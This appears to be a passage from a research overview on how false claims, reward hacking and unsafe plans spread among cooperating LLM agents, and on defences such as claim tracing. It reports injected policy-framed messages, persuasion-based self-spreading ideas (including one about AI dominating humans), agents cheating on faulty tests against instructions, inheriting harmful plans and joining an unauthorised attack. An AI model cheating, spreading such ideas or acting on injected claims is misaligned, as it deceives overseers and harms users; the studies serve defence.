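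An error in one agent usually did little damage, so contagion is far from inevitable. Contagion isn't needed to explain the larger drops in accuracy, because the agents had all read the same false text. Voting theory calls this the shared-evidence problem, and using a stronger model didn't avoid it. The largest of the three Qwen models was the most accurate when there were no errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow.

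### Why did some systems saturate?

Xie and colleagues found that errors spread much more in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, each running three or four agents. They gave the first agent an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted it, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. An agent assigned to review the others' work didn't reliably stop the spread.

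However, to make sure the error took hold, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which developers train models to trust. The result therefore shows how readily the agents passed on something the first one had accepted, but not how easily an outsider could make that agent accept a false claim.

A separate test inserted a single message into the agents' communication, which is closer to a real attack. When the attacker stated a claim plainly, it ended up in the final output in at most 12% of tasks for every combination of framework and type of task except MetaGPT on maths problems, where the rate was 47%. When the attacker presented the claim as a matter of policy or security, the rate rose to 77–100% in five of the frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. The framing mattered more than how the agents were connected. CrewAI and LangGraph both route work through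 a coordinator, but LangGraph was about as vulnerable as the frameworks without one.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors get harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at the second step, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. These figures measure how much work would need redoing, which is bound to grow with time, rather than whether the agents resist correction.

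### Does a coordinator filter errors?

A coordinator can discard a worker's mistake before it reaches other agents, but every worker may receive the coordinator's mistakes. Xie and colleagues compared the two cases by planting the outdated notice in different places.

| Framework | Agents affected, notice given to the coordinator | Agents affected, notice given to a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
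| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The coordinators may deserve less credit than these figures suggest. In a group of four, one affected worker would already be 25% of the agents. If the researchers counted as they did in their main test, the worker often can't have repeated the notice in the first place, perhaps because the coordinator gave it nothing to do.

The best-known figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four multi-agent layouts on six sets of tasks, such as web research, financial analysis and programming. The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while central coordination limits this to 4.4. The last column below is calculated from the paper's average success rates.

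| Layout | Reported error amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised, all agents talk to one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid, a coordinator and some direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised, all contact through a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

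Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3, so independent agents didn't fail 17 times as often. That ratio is slightly above what their average success rates imply. The amplification figure is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Once they took other features of the layouts into account, amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

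It also doesn't measure persuasion. Nobody planted a falsehood in these tests, and the independent agents couldn't have misled one another because they never read one another's work. Their outputs went into the final answer without a check or a vote. The paper's measure of factual errors is more relevant. Layouts in which agents or a coordinator checked the work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents had 4.6% more. That is reasonable evidence that checking removes ordinary mistakes, but it may not apply to planted falsehoods that come with arguments for believing them.

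### What summaries leave out

Coordinators often read summaries instead of the original sources. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) argues that this protects them. The top agent's memory lasts for the whole task, so an error that enters it stays, whereas a worker's errors disappear when the worker finishes, unless they are in its report. With N findings and k tiers, the top agent reads only about N^(1/k) items, or 100 items for 10,000 findings and two tiers. However, He's model assumes that errors in the top agent's memory persist, and the paper did not measure whether they do.

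Summaries also lose true findings. He estimates that a finding has a 57% chance of surviving one summary, and that one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another leads to work that misses the point. At those rates, two tiers of agents would deliver 54% of the findings that a single agent would, and three tiers 29%. He got the 57% from 550 searches that returned exactly one result, by counting how often the agent's next message mentioned that result. Some of the ignored results were probably irrelevant, so a summary written for another agent might keep more of the relevant findings.

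A coordinator needs rebuttals to filter out a false claim, but summaries can drop rebuttals too. Suppose the workers find three pages that contradict a planted claim, and each page has an independent 57% chance of surviving each summary. The chance that none reaches the coordinator is 8% after one summary and 31% after two. Summaries can also drop the planted claim, but its author may have written it to match the question closely. In Lu and Zhang's forecasting tests, a close match helped planted articles get past the relevance filter.

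A coordinator is therefore most useful when the error starts with one worker and the others report evidence against it. It helps little when all the workers have read the same page, and it makes matters worse when the error starts with the coordinator itself.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can pick up forbidden behaviour as well as false claims from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one wrong test, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway.

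Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. The record gave them working code that they might not have thought of, however it was labeled. But adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

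In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it ended at 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

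Imitation may not explain all of that difference. Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems, so cheaters would cluster even if none copied another. Seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

Cheating also spread more slowly than the codeword. With β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, the contagion model predicts the share would rise from 11% to about 80% in three rounds, even allowing for the 64 agents that never cheat. A group of agents has no single β, because β depends on what they are passing on.

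Warnings worked best early. In a smaller test, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning in the team's chat when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

The habit of cheating usually didn't last. In the networks, none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem was a cheat. Within a single conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so losing information at a handoff can evidently help as well as harm.

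Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A group that includes such a model has at least one member that won't pass the cheat on, although Vaid didn't test mixed groups.

These results don't carry over directly to planted falsehoods. Cheating did pass the test, so an agent could copy it without believing anything untrue. A false product review offers the agent no such reward.

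### Inheriting unsafe work

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why a group can be at risk even when its members rarely misbehave on their own. It treats starting an unsafe plan, adopting one and recovering as separate events. If each affected agent leads an average of r others to follow it, and r is below 1, one initial failure affects about 1/(1 − r) agents in total. That is two agents when r is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Making the first failure rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but not their size.

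Wu and colleagues tested adoption on 20 tasks. The agents took a harmful action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, depending on the model, but in 40% to 95% when they took over work in which an unsafe plan was already under way. The latter rate was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user directly asked for the same harmful result. The researchers had generated the unsafe work with a model modified for the purpose, and they presented it as the history of the task, not as a message from another agent. They didn't observe any agent passing the plan on to a third, so r remains unknown.

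Real incidents suggest that errors do spread between agents, but they don't show how strong the effect is. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. One agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and others came across these proofs while looking for useful techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

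Wu and colleagues cite reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were already misbehaving as much as it led others to misbehave.

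### Ideas that copy themselves

An attacker can also design a message so that any agent that accepts it will pass it on. Earlier work did this with prompt injections that made agents repeat them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studies attacks that rely on persuasion, in which an agent adopts a belief or goal and then promotes it to others. The paper uses an automated search to find versions that spread well, so its results show what a persistent attacker might achieve, not what is likely to arise by accident.

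In one setting, six agents shared a software project, and one of them started with a particular idea. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread to some extent in every model tested, but harmful ones spread less. An idea about AI systems dominating humans took hold in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible.

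Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest. This may be partly because the search had optimised the ideas for a group in which the first agent could message everyone. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers consider the risk real but limited for now.

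### Tracing claims back to their origin

Xie and colleagues' defence is meant to restore the provenance lost in handoffs. Software between the agents splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record, and returns claims that contradict it to the agent that made them, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. It has three settings for the remaining, uncertain claims. The lightest forwards them with a label, the middle one checks those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strictest checks them all.

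The table averages the results over three frameworks and three kinds of attack, including the plain claims that mostly failed anyway.

| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Output both free of it and usable | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracing, lightest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
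| Claim tracing, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| A guard that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

Removing single claims preserved the rest of the work, while the two guards often stopped the false claim by stopping the whole task. Detection alone had almost no effect. When the researchers turned off the step that blocks and returns claims, 3% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2% with no defence.

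The lightest setting did nearly as well as the strictest, probably because many of the planted claims conflicted with something in the task, such as the data source the user had specified. The lightest setting would label a claim about an unknown product as uncertain and send it on, because nothing on record would conflict with it. The stricter settings would try to check the claim, but in these tests they used a knowledge base that the researchers had built. On the open web, the checker might find the attacker's other pages, as happened to the second agent in Zhu and colleagues' tests of research reports. The tests of these settings also didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence.

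Claim tracing also requires one party to see all the messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents increasingly deal with agents from other organisations, so failures can arise outside any single organisation's controls. A company could trace a claim through its own agents, but if the claim came from a supplier's agent, the company couldn't see the web page that had misled that agent unless the supplier passed the source along with the claim.
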